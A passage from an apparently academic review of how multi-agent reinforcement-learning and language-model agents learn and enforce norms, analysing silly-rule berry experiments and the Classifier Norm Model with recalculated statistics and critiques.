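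If that is right, populations that punish more early on should suffer less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with poisoning in the second fifth. They also used the single-object tests to compare how readily agents zapped the marked agent with how readily they later ate the pink berry.

| Comparison across 15 populations | Important rule only | Important and silly rule |
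|---|---|---|
| Early punishment and later time poisoned, full game | r = −0.79, p = 0.0004 | r = −0.39, p = 0.15 |
| Early zapping and later eating of pink berries, single-object tests | r = −0.86, p < 0.0001 | r = −0.46, p = 0.085 |

All four correlations have the expected sign, but neither of those with the silly rule is statistically significant. With fifteen populations, a correlation of −0.39 is compatible with true values from about −0.75 to +0.15 (calculated here). An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), reported −0.5 (p = 0.057) for the same comparison, so the evidence is weaker in the published version. The manuscript reasonably suggests that the correlation is weak because the silly rule makes punishment frequent in every population, which leaves less variation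 to correlate with anything.

Even the strong correlations have another possible explanation. Some populations may have learned faster, for example because their networks got better at recognizing objects early on. They would then have started both punishing and avoiding pink sooner, without one causing the other. Testing agents one at a time doesn't rule this out. The comparison between the two sets of rules is better evidence, because the experimenters decided which populations got the silly rule. It shows that the silly rule caused the gain, but not that it did so through practice.

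A possible alternative explanation is that part of the silly rule's advantage may have come from avoiding relapses. In the 2020 version, some populations with only the important rule learned to stop zapping unmarked agents and later relapsed, but no population with the silly rule did. Each misdirected zap loses the group 55 points. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning but do not determine its cause.

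They also varied the game in experiments not included in the published article, using groups of six to ten agents, 16 to 28 berry colors, and poison delays of 50 to 150 steps. The silly rule tended to help more in larger groups, where offenders are closer by, and when the poison was harder to identify. Both patterns fit the practice explanation, but neither was consistent. The benefit was greatest with eight agents, the number used in the main experiment, and smaller with nine or ten. This raises some doubt about how far the result extends beyond the original settings.

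The more basic problem is that the game makes enforcement transferable by design. Both offenses produce the same mark, so a punisher only has to learn to zap agents of one color and doesn't need to know that there are two rules. A stricter experiment would give each offense its own mark, or train a population on one taboo and then replace it with another. Chasing and aiming should still carry over, but agents would have to learn to recognize the new offenders.

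If the practice explanation is right, marked dummies wandering around the map should help as much as a silly rule does, without putting any food off limits. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Silly rules as a source of information

Silly rules could also help by showing members of a group how many of the others are willing to punish. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield made this argument in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), before the berry experiments. They define a rule as important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and as silly if following it doesn't.

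Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this mockery as the best evidence that the practices are rules and not just habits. An onlooker can also learn from it that these people respond when somebody breaks a rule, without anybody having to steal or cheat first.

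In their model, two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Some members always punish as bystanders and others never do, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is zero either way. Members know the rules but must estimate the share of punishers in the group from what they see. They can leave permanently at any time for a payoff of zero. Punishers lose a small amount *c* at each meeting to signal that they will punish. Ignoring this loss, staying is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers.

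Meetings under silly rules are in addition to the important ones. If *d* is the share of meetings that fall under silly rules, then at *d* = 0.9 a member observes other people's willingness to punish in ten meetings while risking a loss in only one of them.

When signaling is free, enough silly rules can remove almost all of the risk of finding out what share of members are punishers. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides whether to stay. The expected number of important meetings among these is √(1 − *d*). The member watches ten meetings at *d* = 0.99, with 0.1 important ones expected, and a hundred at *d* = 0.9999, with 0.01 expected (both examples calculated here). As *d* approaches 1, the member learns the true share of punishers and risks almost nothing.

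Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 members with a signaling cost. They represented each member's belief as counts of punishers and non-punishers already seen. A confident member starts with counts of 30 and 20, and a shaken one with 1.2 and 0.8. Both expect 60% of the group to be punishers, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers the confident member's estimate to 59% and the shaken member's to 40%, which is too low for staying to be worthwhile (calculated here).

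| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' beliefs | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | Confident | More groups shrink or collapse |
| False alarm | 60% | Shaken | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | Shaken | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the false alarm, about 75% of the groups with *d* = 0.9 still existed after an average of 250 important meetings per member, and they had about 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized, if they survived at all. In a real decline, a quick collapse is better because members lose by staying.

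Members in this model learn only how common punishers are. They don't get better at punishing or decide whether to punish. In the berry game, agents can't leave the group, and their difficulty is learning how to punish. The two arguments are therefore separate, and both could be true of the same group.

In both cases, however, silly rules help only while there is something left to learn. Once members are sure how many punishers there are, silly rules burden the group without helping it. In the berry game, the gain disappeared later in training. Human societies keep their silly rules for generations, so under either argument something must keep renewing the need to learn, such as newcomers or repeated shocks to confidence. Newcomers fit the information argument better, because someone who joins a group of skilled punishers doesn't know how reliable they are, but the group no longer needs the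 practice. Köster and colleagues trained all their agents from scratch together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when new agents join.

### What the experimenters supplied

Without the bounty, a self-interested agent in the berry game would have no reason to enforce the taboo. It would lose 20 points for every zap, and the agent it zapped would get the benefit of avoiding poison. In the published article, Köster and colleagues describe the bounty as an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" and say that they have not shown that punishment will evolve. They suggest several possible sources of such a reward among humans, including gratitude from victims and a tendency to punish whatever others punish, backed by punishment of those who don't.

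In Wang and colleagues' evolutionary model, the bounty would correspond to an extra payoff of 35 for punishing an offender, with a cost of 20, and to no extra payoff when there is no offense. The model predicts that everyone will then comply but some watchers may not punish. The comparison is loose because the berry agents learn rather than evolve, but it suggests that enforcement could weaken once offenses become rare, since nothing rewards agents for staying ready to punish.

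The important rule in the berry game is also unusual because it protects the agent that obeys it. Poison harms only the eater, so the rule wouldn't count as important under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, which requires a benefit to somebody else. Every agent would benefit from avoiding pink berries, and the only problem is that agents can't work this out for themselves. In Commons Harvest or Clean Up, by contrast, an agent can know what the group needs and still do better by not doing it. The experiment therefore shows that punishment can make up for missing knowledge, but not that a silly rule would help a group whose members' interests conflict.

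Agents trained to collect a bounty will also enforce a harmful rule. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, found something similar among people who were offered no bounty. They changed the public goods game so that contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group. When players could punish one another, they contributed more, and the group ended up poorer. A silly rule is a mild case of a harmful rule, and the berry game doesn't show how much harm an extra rule can do before it outweighs the value of the practice it gives the agents.

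### Supplied rules in language-model groups

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same division of labor to agents built on language models. The experimenters write the norms into the agents' instructions, and agents can report one another for violations. In the simplest version, any reported agent is removed and earns nothing more. The agents compete for a limited total reward, so they again have a selfish motive to remove rivals.

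*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used silly rules to study compliance alone. A newcomer joins a group of language-model agents that discuss exam questions. The group follows a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and refuses to share its reasoning with a newcomer that breaks the rule. The rules are arbitrary so that a model can't already know them from its training data.

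Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rule. They did better with an added component that compared their drafts with the group's messages and edited them to fit. But when individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too. They kept doing this under a 200-word limit, even when a habit used many words, such as opening each answer with a sonnet. The berry agents learned to avoid the taboo colors specifically, but they had hundreds of millions of practice steps and a penalty tied only to those colors.

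Each berry agent learned to comply mainly from the zaps it received itself. *NormGym* (2026) reports the same dependence in language-model agents, which learned unfamiliar norms from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow them. Further training made little difference. A newcomer to a group of such agents will therefore comply only after being punished itself, however many others it has seen punished.

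## Learning the rule from other agents' punishments

In the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), which Vinitsky and colleagues released in 2021 and published in final form in 2023, a behavior counts as wrong only if agents in the group tend to punish it. In the berry game, by contrast, the experimenters decided which berries were taboo. Each CNM agent trains a classifier to predict when other agents will punish, and it earns a small pseudoreward for punishing in the same situations.

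Training repeats a short loop, given here for the planting game:

1. Sixteen agents, each with its own neural networks, play for 100 steps.
2. The environment records every chance that one agent had to zap another, and whether it fired. All agents can read the whole record.
3. Each agent adjusts its classifier to fit the record better.
4. Each agent compares its own zaps with its classifier's predictions, adds a pseudoreward or a penalty for each zap, and adjusts its policy to earn more in total.

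The classifiers stop learning after 100 million steps in the planting game, or 50 million in the clean-up game, and the rest of the loop continues.

### What goes into the record

Vinitsky and colleagues define a Markov game with sanctions, in which all agents know which events count as punishment. A pair of agents (i, j) is a sanctioning opportunity if agent *i* could punish agent *j* with its next action. In the experiments, agent *i* can do this when its beam is ready and agent *j* is within range, which is three squares ahead and one to either side. Firing then counts as a disapproval event and not firing counts as an approval event, even if agent *i* didn't fire only because it was eating.

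A Markov game with public sanctions adds a list that every agent receives after each step:

B = {(i, j, c, z)}

The list has one entry for each opportunity in the previous step. The value z is 1 if agent *i* zapped agent *j* and 0 if it didn't. The context c is what agent *i* had seen and done up to that point.

In these experiments, the context is a single image of the agent's view of the 11-by-11 grid of squares around it, though in principle it could be the agent's whole history. One image is enough because agents carry visible traces of what they have been doing. Vinitsky and colleagues give the analogy of a child with chocolate all over its face, whom you can scold for stealing a cookie without having seen the theft.

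In the planting game, an agent takes on the color of the berry it last planted, and it may turn grey when it eats a berry. The probability is one minus the share of the field that has the most common color, so it is two in three when the three colors are equally common and one in ten when one color fills 90% of the field. Vinitsky and colleagues added this feature because agents had learned to recolor berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free riders. In the clean-up game, an agent turns grey when it eats a 21st apple in a row without cleaning.

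The experimenters therefore supplied no rule, but they did decide which behaviors an agent could recognize from a single image. Agents can't learn a norm about a behavior that leaves no visible trace in that image. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving the classifier short video clips instead.

### Why share punishments and not rewards

Most earlier methods that reliably got self-interested agents to cooperate needed more information than this. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, for example, needed every other agent's running total of rewards. Other methods give agents access to one another's policies, or train all the agents together in a simulator before releasing them.

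Vinitsky and colleagues consider systems such as self-driving cars from competing companies, and give three reasons why rewards might stay private. A company may want to change its cars' reward function without affecting everyone else's cars. It may also be unable to publish the function because it is a trade secret or was built from users' private data. Finally, some drivers are human, and people can't broadcast their rewards from moment to moment.

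In the driving example, both people and self-driving cars can sanction other drivers by honking. A driver has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another car is within earshot, and honking counts as disapproval while staying quiet counts as approval. A shared database of honks could let a self-driving car learn the local driving customs when it arrives in a new city. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, so some entries would not be responses to bad driving. Vinitsky and colleagues reply that a driver may feel punished by a warning too, and that the overall pattern of honks is what changes people's driving.

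However, the record includes more than punishments, because it also has an entry for every time an agent did not fire, and each entry contains the image the agent saw. The record is in effect a large sample of every agent's policy for deciding whether to fire. This is still much less than a full policy or a reward function. But Vinitsky and colleagues imagine cars streaming dashboard video and sound to the database, and a company that wanted to keep its camera footage private would have reason to object. Alternatively, each agent can learn only from the events it sees itself, which Vinitsky and colleagues tried in a separate experiment.

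### Fitting the classifier

The classifier Ψ takes a context c and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an agent in that situation would fire. In the main text of the paper, each agent trains its classifier to minimize the average of a standard loss, called binary cross-entropy, over the M opportunities in the record:

L = (1/M) Σ [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

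If the classifier outputs 0.9, an entry adds 0.11 to the sum when the agent in the record fired and 2.30 when it held fire. With enough data, the output that minimizes this loss is the fraction of the time that agents fire in contexts like c.

Each agent fits its own classifier to the same record, so their predictions should be similar. This is looser than Hadfield and Weingast's public classification because CNM agents share only the evidence. They are most likely to disagree where the evidence is weak.

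The classifier learns both from other agents' zaps and from cases where they did not zap. Language models in *NormGym* made little use of the second kind of evidence. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It observed other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but dropped the rule only after it was penalized for a move of its own. In CNM, each of those 173 moves would enter the loss as an approval event and lower the classifier's output. CNM has one advantage in this comparison, because its classifier has tens of millions of steps to learn the rule, while a newcomer in *NormGym* has 200.

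The classifier isn't given the reason for a zap. If agents zap neighbors mostly to keep them away from ripe berries, the classifier will learn that a neighbor near a ripe berry tends to get zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that classifiers first learn simple patterns like this one. The pseudoreward then turns such a prediction into a rule.

### A reward for agreeing with the group

An agent's classifier endorses a zap if its output for the agent's current view is at least 0.5. The pseudoreward Ω then depends on what the agent does:

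| | Output of 0.5 or more | Output below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent zaps a neighbor | +α | −β |
| Agent holds fire | 0 | 0 |

The agent trains its policy to maximize the discounted sum of its ordinary rewards and these pseudorewards, Σ γᵗ(rₜ + Ωₜ). In the main runs, β is twice α. By this report's calculation, an agent that zapped without regard to its classifier would therefore gain from the pseudorewards only if more than two thirds of its zaps happened to match the classifier's output.

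In the planting game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1, or 2 if it is the agent's preferred color. An agent therefore needs five endorsed zaps to earn as much as one ordinary berry, and an unendorsed zap is still worthwhile if it wins a berry the agent would otherwise have lost. In the clean-up game, α is 1 and β is 2, so an endorsed zap earns as much as an apple.

Like the bounty in the berry game, this pseudoreward gives each agent a private reason to punish. The berry game gave its bounty for hitting an agent that had actually broken a rule, whereas a CNM agent earns its pseudoreward for matching a prediction about the group. The experimenters supplied the motive in both designs. Vinitsky and colleagues say that they assume this motive, on the grounds that people also seem inclined to disapprove of whatever their group disapproves of.

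CNM's six designers chose α and β by trying three pairs of values in the planting game and two in the clean-up game. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), a group that includes four of the six, argue against theories of norms that depend on such numbers. Small changes in the numbers can alter the results dramatically, they argue, and researchers have little to guide the choice. They propose that people follow norms by completing familiar patterns of behavior, much as a language model completes a text, without maximizing any reward.

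The classifier's prediction also enters the policy directly. The policy network passes the agent's view through two convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, then two further layers, and finally a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next and produces the action. Just before the recurrent layer, the network receives an extra input that is 1 if the classifier classifies a zap as appropriate and 0 if it doesn't. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn from its pseudorewards when a zap will earn one. The classifier is a separate network with a similar design but no memory, and training the policy can't change it. Otherwise, training might adjust the classifier to fit the zaps the agent already tends to fire.

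A CNM agent learns to comply by getting zapped, as the berry agents did. The classifier and pseudoreward don't directly teach it to comply. The classifier's input is the view of an agent that could fire, so its output is about the neighbors in that view, not the agent's own conduct. An agent also gets no pseudoreward for planting the approved color.

Judging others and complying are separate skills in language models too. *NormGym* trained a small model on some hidden rules and tested it on others. When trained only to judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule, the model finished no task without a violation. Combining this training with practice in choosing permitted actions raised the success rate to 13.7%, from 2.0% with the practice alone.

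### More often than average

Under the loss in the main text, the 0.5 threshold would mean that a classifier classifies a zap as appropriate if agents in that situation zapped at least half the time. Early in training, hardly any situation would qualify, because agents pass up most of their opportunities to zap.

The paper's appendix describes a different calculation. From each batch, an agent draws 32 cases in which somebody fired and 1,024 in which nobody did. It averages the loss over each set separately and adds the two averages:

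L = −(1/32) Σ log Ψ(c) − (1/1024) Σ log(1 − Ψ(c))

The first sum covers the zaps, and the second covers the cases where an agent refrained from zapping. Each zap in the sample counts 32 times as much as each of those cases. The appendix prints the formula without the minus signs, which must be a mistake, because an agent minimizing that version would learn the opposite of the pattern.

What follows in this section is this reference's own reasoning from that formula, except where it names a source. Suppose that agents fire in a fraction q of the opportunities with context c, and in a fraction q̄ of all opportunities. The output that minimizes the loss is then

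Ψ(c) = (q / q̄) / [ q / q̄ + (1 − q) / (1 − q̄) ]

This is 0.5 exactly when q equals q̄. The classifier therefore classifies a zap as approved if agents zap more often in that situation than they do on average, even if they zap there only one time in ten.

Suppose that in 1,000 opportunities to zap, the neighbor is a grey free rider 250 times and a red planter 750 times. Agents zap the free riders 8% of the time and the planters 4% of the time.

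| | Grey free riders | Red planters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Zaps | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Holding fire | 230 | 720 | 950 |
| Share of all zaps | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Share of all cases of holding fire | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Output with separate averages | 0.62 | 0.44 | |
| Output with the main text's loss | 0.08 | 0.04 | |

For grey, the output is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.24), or about 0.62. For red, it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.76), or about 0.44. Red planters received more zaps than grey free riders did, but they made up most of the agents that others had a chance to zap.

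In the planting game, the next zap at a grey neighbor would then bring a reward of 0.2 and the next zap at a red one a penalty of 0.4, so a difference of four percentage points would have become a firm rule. With the main text's loss, neither output comes near 0.5, so every zap would bring a penalty of 0.4, and agents would learn to zap only when they had a selfish reason.

This result depends on averaging the 32 zaps separately from the 1,024 other cases, not on the sample sizes alone. If agents pooled all the cases into one average, the output for grey would be about 0.05, and no zap would be endorsed.

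This effect also occurs in medicine. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used data on ovarian tumors, about 20% of which were malignant. A standard model with a threshold of 50% identified about 30% of the malignant tumors. Balancing the two classes in the training data raised this to roughly 70% to 75%, but lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumors in the training set, had much the same effect without changing the data. Balancing also made the models badly overestimate the probability of cancer, which the researchers warn could lead doctors to treat too many patients. The equivalent error in CNM is to treat a behavior that agents occasionally punish as one the group disapproves of.

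Vinitsky and colleagues measured their classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on zaps and the accuracy on cases of holding fire. This measure favors the same threshold. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a formula for the best balanced accuracy any classifier can reach, in which the best prediction changes where a case's probability of a zap equals the overall rate of zaps. In the example, a classifier that endorses zapping grey and not red has a balanced accuracy of 58%, barely better than guessing. Its ordinary accuracy would be 74%, well below the 95% for a classifier that always predicts holding fire.

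CNM probably could not get started without the low threshold, because agents begin with nearly random behavior and zap grey and red neighbors at similar rates. But the low threshold also makes the choice of rule sensitive to chance. If agents had the same 5% chance of zapping either color, a gap of one or two percentage points would be common in a record of 1,000 opportunities. That gap is enough to put one color above 0.5 and the other below it, at least until new data arrives.

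### Patterns that confirm themselves

By the time new data arrives, the agents have started responding to their pseudorewards by firing more at grey neighbors and less at red ones. The classifiers then fit a stronger version of the pattern they helped create. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The table illustrates it with invented firing rates, using 250 grey and 750 red neighbors in every row except the third.

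| Situation | Rate of firing at grey / red | Output for grey / red | Endorsed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the example | 8% / 4% | 0.62 / 0.44 | Grey |
| Agents have responded to the pseudoreward | 30% / 2% | 0.81 / 0.17 | Grey |
| Same rates, but only 10 in 1,000 neighbors are grey | 30% / 2% | 0.95 / 0.47 | Grey |
| Opposite start | 4% / 8% | 0.36 / 0.54 | Red |
| Agents fire at nearly everyone | 96% / 92% | 0.64 / 0.46 | Grey |
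| Agents fire at everyone | 100% / 100% | Both move toward 1 | Both |

A pattern of punishment is self-confirming if classifiers that agents train on it endorse the same zaps. In the second row, the classifier endorses the same zaps as before, but its balanced accuracy has risen from 58% to 82% because the agents' behavior has moved closer to its predictions.

If agents instead happen to fire more at red planters at first, the classifiers endorse that, and the group punishes the agents that plant and spares those that only eat. With four visible colors (grey, red, green and blue), there are 14 ways to punish some colors and spare the rest. Each pattern reinforces itself as long as agents respond to the pseudoreward by firing more often at the endorsed colors than at the others.

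Zapping everyone can also reinforce itself. If agents fire at every opportunity, the classifiers train only on examples of zapping, so their outputs rise toward 1 for every input and every zap earns the pseudoreward. In a two-player game, agents that Tang and colleagues label CNM ended up punishing every action.

With separate averages, however, universal punishment is unstable. In the fifth row of the table, agents fire at almost everyone but slightly less often at red neighbors. The classifiers therefore stop classifying red neighbors as punishable, and the pattern starts to turn into a rule against grey. With the main text's loss, both outputs would be above 0.9 and the pattern would hold. Complete peace is also unstable, because a few stray zaps have as much total weight in the loss as all the cases of holding fire. The classifier will treat whichever situation those zaps happen to fall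 in most often as an offense, so an agent using it will nearly always find something to punish.

The third row shows a problem that arises when a norm works. Once agents have learned not to be grey, nearly all the remaining zaps hit red planters, because there is hardly anyone else to hit. The average rate of firing falls toward the rate for red, so the output for red climbs from 0.17 to 0.47, although agents treat red planters exactly as they did before. If grey agents disappeared, the output would reach 0.5 and the classifiers would label zapping the planters as approved. Planters in some positions, such as beside a ripe berry, could cross that threshold well before then. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifiers partway because of a related concern, that a network would lose the ability to classify a behavior that no longer occurs.

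The mark on a recently zapped agent might also become part of a norm. The zapped agent is frozen, so the agent that fired may still be facing it when the beam is ready again. If agents fire at marked neighbors more often than average for any reason, the classifiers will classify this as approved, and the group will punish agents because they were recently punished. This possibility is inferred from the design, not from observed results.

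Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative, meaning that acting on them influences the outcomes they predict. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions are accurate for the outcomes that follow from using it. Retraining such a model on the data it produces gives the same model back (*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026). Stability does not imply that the outcome is good. A single stable model may not exist if predictions affect outcomes strongly, or if the loss is not strongly convex, as is generally the case for neural networks. Vinitsky and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how CNM agents select and stabilize a pattern.

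In other models, too, punishment can enforce a rule regardless of its content. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied groups in which every member must reward and punish according to a shared table of rules. They note that a suitable table can teach the members any behavior, whether or not it helps them. Their model therefore changes the table a little at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for complicated tables.

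CNM has no such step, and neither the classifier's loss nor the pseudoreward includes the group's return. Agents' own rewards still have some influence, because they affect what agents plant and whom they zap before the classifiers settle. In the planting game, the agents' tastes make red and green more likely starting points. But if enough agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap the free riders around them, the classifiers will learn to classify planting blue as acceptable, and the group can settle on blue even though none of its members prefer it.

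## Whether the learned norm forms, helps and lasts

Vinitsky and colleagues trained two kinds of groups in the planting game and in the clean-up game with two types of pollution. In CNM groups, every agent had a classifier and earned pseudorewards. Agents in baseline groups had neither, but used the same learning algorithm and could fire the same beam. They trained 20 groups of each kind in the planting game and 10 of each in the clean-up game. Groups of the same kind differed in their random starting points and randomly drawn learning settings.

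### What the groups stood to gain

Vinitsky and colleagues' version of the planting game started every episode with 384 berry plants, about a third of them in each color. Because the colors were reset, a group's habit of planting red carried over only in the agents' networks, and the group had to replant the field in each episode.

The figures below, calculated for this reference from the published growth rates, show what a group could gain by agreeing on a color. The calculation assumes that agents pick berries as soon as they ripen and that all agents get an equal share of each color.

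| Field | Berries per step | Reward per berry, red-preferring agents | Reward per berry, green-preferring agents | Group's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.12 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| All red | 0.37 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

Both games used the two-stage zap, in which the first hit only freezes and marks the target, and a second hit soon afterwards also deducts 10 reward. At the highest growth rate, each agent gets about one berry every 43 steps, so an agent frozen for 25 steps misses roughly 0.6 of a berry, while the 10-point penalty equals the reward from over 400 steps of eating ordinary berries. Nearly all of the punishment therefore comes from the second zap. The penalty also reduces the group's total reward, and one every 50 steps would cancel the whole gain from turning a mixed field blue.

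In the clean-up game, apples are supposed to stop growing when the two types of pollution are equally common. The paper gives the probability that an apple grows as 0.05 × [1 − 0.25 × (p(1 − p))¹⁰], where p is one type's share of all pollution. This is almost exactly 0.05 for every value of p, so it must be a misprint. If p(1 − p) is meant to be divided by 0.25 before being raised to the tenth power, growth is zero at an even split, as the text describes. It rises to about a third of its maximum at a 60/40 split, 82% at 70/30 and 99% at 80/20. On this reading, apples grow well with only a moderate imbalance, so a group needs less agreement than in the planting game.

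### Accuracy, agreement and returns

The classifiers quickly learned to predict zaps. In trial runs, their balanced accuracy passed 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Vinitsky and colleagues also trained a classifier whose predictions had no effect on the agents. Accuracy settled faster than it did for that classifier when the agents earned pseudorewards, because they changed their zapping to fit the predictions, so high accuracy partly reflects how closely the agents followed the classifiers.

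CNM groups in the planting game came closer to agreeing on a color than baseline groups. The most common color filled more than half the field on average in the second half of an episode. At a 50% share, with the other two colors at a quarter each, berries ripen only about 13% faster than in an even mix, whereas an 80% share doubles the rate (both calculated here). But individual groups varied a lot around the average share. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted each group's mix of colors as a point in a triangle whose corners represent single-color fields. Baseline groups mostly stayed near the center, while CNM groups moved toward the corners.

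A point near the center can mean that nobody is planting (free riding) or that agents are planting different colors and undoing one another's work (the start-up problem). The plot therefore shows that CNM helped with the two problems combined, but not how much it helped with each.

Collective returns, which include the penalties from zaps, were also higher in CNM groups. In the clean-up game too, CNM groups had a larger imbalance between the two types of pollution and a higher collective return.

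CNM groups did not zap less than baseline groups, so less fighting doesn't explain their higher returns. The gain seems to have come from which agents they zapped and when. Some of it could have come from spreading zaps across more agents, because an agent zapped twice within 50 steps loses 10 reward, while an agent zapped once is only frozen. Counting first and second zaps separately would show how much this mattered.

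Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million steps. Groups that reached a corner of the triangle mostly stayed there, although a few shifted slightly and one returned to complete free riding. One such return in 20 groups is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25% (calculated here).

### Two measures of punishment for deviating

A field can stay red without any norm, for instance because red berries ripen fastest once most of the field is red. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore checked whether agents that departed from the group's usual behavior were more likely to get zapped. An agent's color shows what it has been doing, so they estimated the probability of a zap for each color and compared these probabilities in two ratios:

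- free riding: p(zapped | grey) / p(zapped | dominant color)
- switching: p(zapped | second most common color) / p(zapped | dominant color)

They obtained the probabilities with Bayes' rule, p(zapped | color) = p(color | zapped) × p(zapped) / p(color). The overall probability of a zap cancels in each ratio. In the previous section's invented example, grey agents are 25% of the neighbors and receive 40% of the zaps, while red agents are 75% and receive 60%. The ratio is (0.40/0.25) / (0.60/0.75) = 2, so a free rider (grey) in that group is twice as likely to get zapped as a planter (red).

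In the planting game, the classifier clearly raised the first ratio early in training. In the clean-up game, the effect was noisier but still visible later. The second ratio rose more, so the penalty for supporting the wrong color or cleaning the wrong pollution was the clearer effect.

These ratios correspond to two ways theorists think norms help. Yaman and colleagues, in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, distinguish norms that change the payoffs, so that free riding is no longer worthwhile, from norms that select one of several equilibria. CNM appears to do both, and the evidence that it selects an equilibrium is stronger.

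One reason may be that free riding becomes harder to see as the norm succeeds. If the dominant color fills 90% of the field, an agent that planted once can eat ten berries on average before it turns grey. By contrast, an agent that replants a berry in the wrong color shows that color immediately.

The ratios also don't separate how agents treat a color from how often they meet it. If free riders spend more time near ripe berries, where other agents gather, they may come within range twice as often as planters do. A ratio calculated over all agents' time would then be 2 even if everyone treated the two colors identically. A free rider deciding whether to plant faces the same risk of a zap whatever the cause, but the ratio wouldn't show that the group disapproves of free riding. Calculating it only over cases where an agent was within range would show whether the group treats the colors differently.

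### Groups that settled on blue

Some CNM groups turned their fields blue, although no agent prefers blue. The bandwagon effect can strengthen an early run of blue planting as easily as it can any other pattern.

Agents can also adopt an unpopular color without a classifier. The original version of the planting game, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, had 24 agents and five colors, one of which no agent preferred. Ordinary learning agents established conventions in this game and sometimes acted against their own preferences to support them. In that study, a group has a convention if its agents plant a different color from the one their preferences alone would predict. A blue field is an especially clear case, because no agent prefers blue.

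Once a group has settled on blue, switching to red is hard even if nobody punishes it. Suppose agents gradually switch from planting blue to planting red, and the field reflects what they plant. Given the growth rates and assumptions in the table above, the group's reward falls until red fills 40% of the field, where the reward is 40% lower than it was under blue. The reward returns to its starting level only when red reaches 80%. Even agents that prefer red earn less than they did under blue until red fills two thirds of the field. Any zaps aimed at red planters add to these losses.

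*Understanding Norm Change* (2017) finds the same pattern in a simpler game with two possible norms. Players earn *a* if everyone follows the first norm and a larger amount *b* if everyone follows the second. They lose a fraction *c* of their payoff if they meet someone who follows the other norm. The lower-paying norm is stable if *c* is more than (*b* − *a*)/*b*. With blue worth 1 and red worth 1.5 on average, the threshold is one third. A single red plant in a blue field ripens almost 400 times more slowly than its neighbors, so a lone red planter loses nearly all of its payoff, well over the one-third threshold.

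*Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, which models two populations with incompatible preferences, similarly finds that norms naturally tend to form "whatever their content may be". A norm's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it is the best one available.

Blue is a good norm compared with an even mix, since it more than doubles the group's reward. But a red field would give the half of the agents that prefer red twice as much per berry as a blue one, without reducing the others' reward, and a green field would do the same for the half that prefers green. Blue's one advantage over red or green is that both halves earn the same, but only because neither gets the extra reward.

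Vinitsky and colleagues call their analysis of why CNM tends to find beneficial norms preliminary. They say there may be games where it would select only harmful or deeply unfair ones. They consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, which have many bad norms, but it would presumably be a defect in agents built for a practical task.

### Why the classifiers have to stop learning

In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning partway through training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them learn throughout training in the clean-up game, collective return rose sharply early on and then quickly fell.

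They suggest two possible causes, the first of which is accidental punishment. Agents sometimes act at random to discover better actions, so they occasionally zap a cooperating agent. Once free riding is rare, these accidents make up most of the remaining zaps, and the classifiers may learn to approve of punishing cooperators.

The classifier's weighted loss would make this worse, because it raises the output for cooperators as free riders become rare. As an invented example, suppose agents zap free riders 30% of the time, cleaners 2% of the time, and cleaners standing beside a ripe apple 3% of the time. The output for a cleaner beside an apple is about 0.24 if a quarter of neighbors are free riders, but 0.60 if only one in a thousand is. In the second case, zapping that cleaner would earn a pseudoreward.

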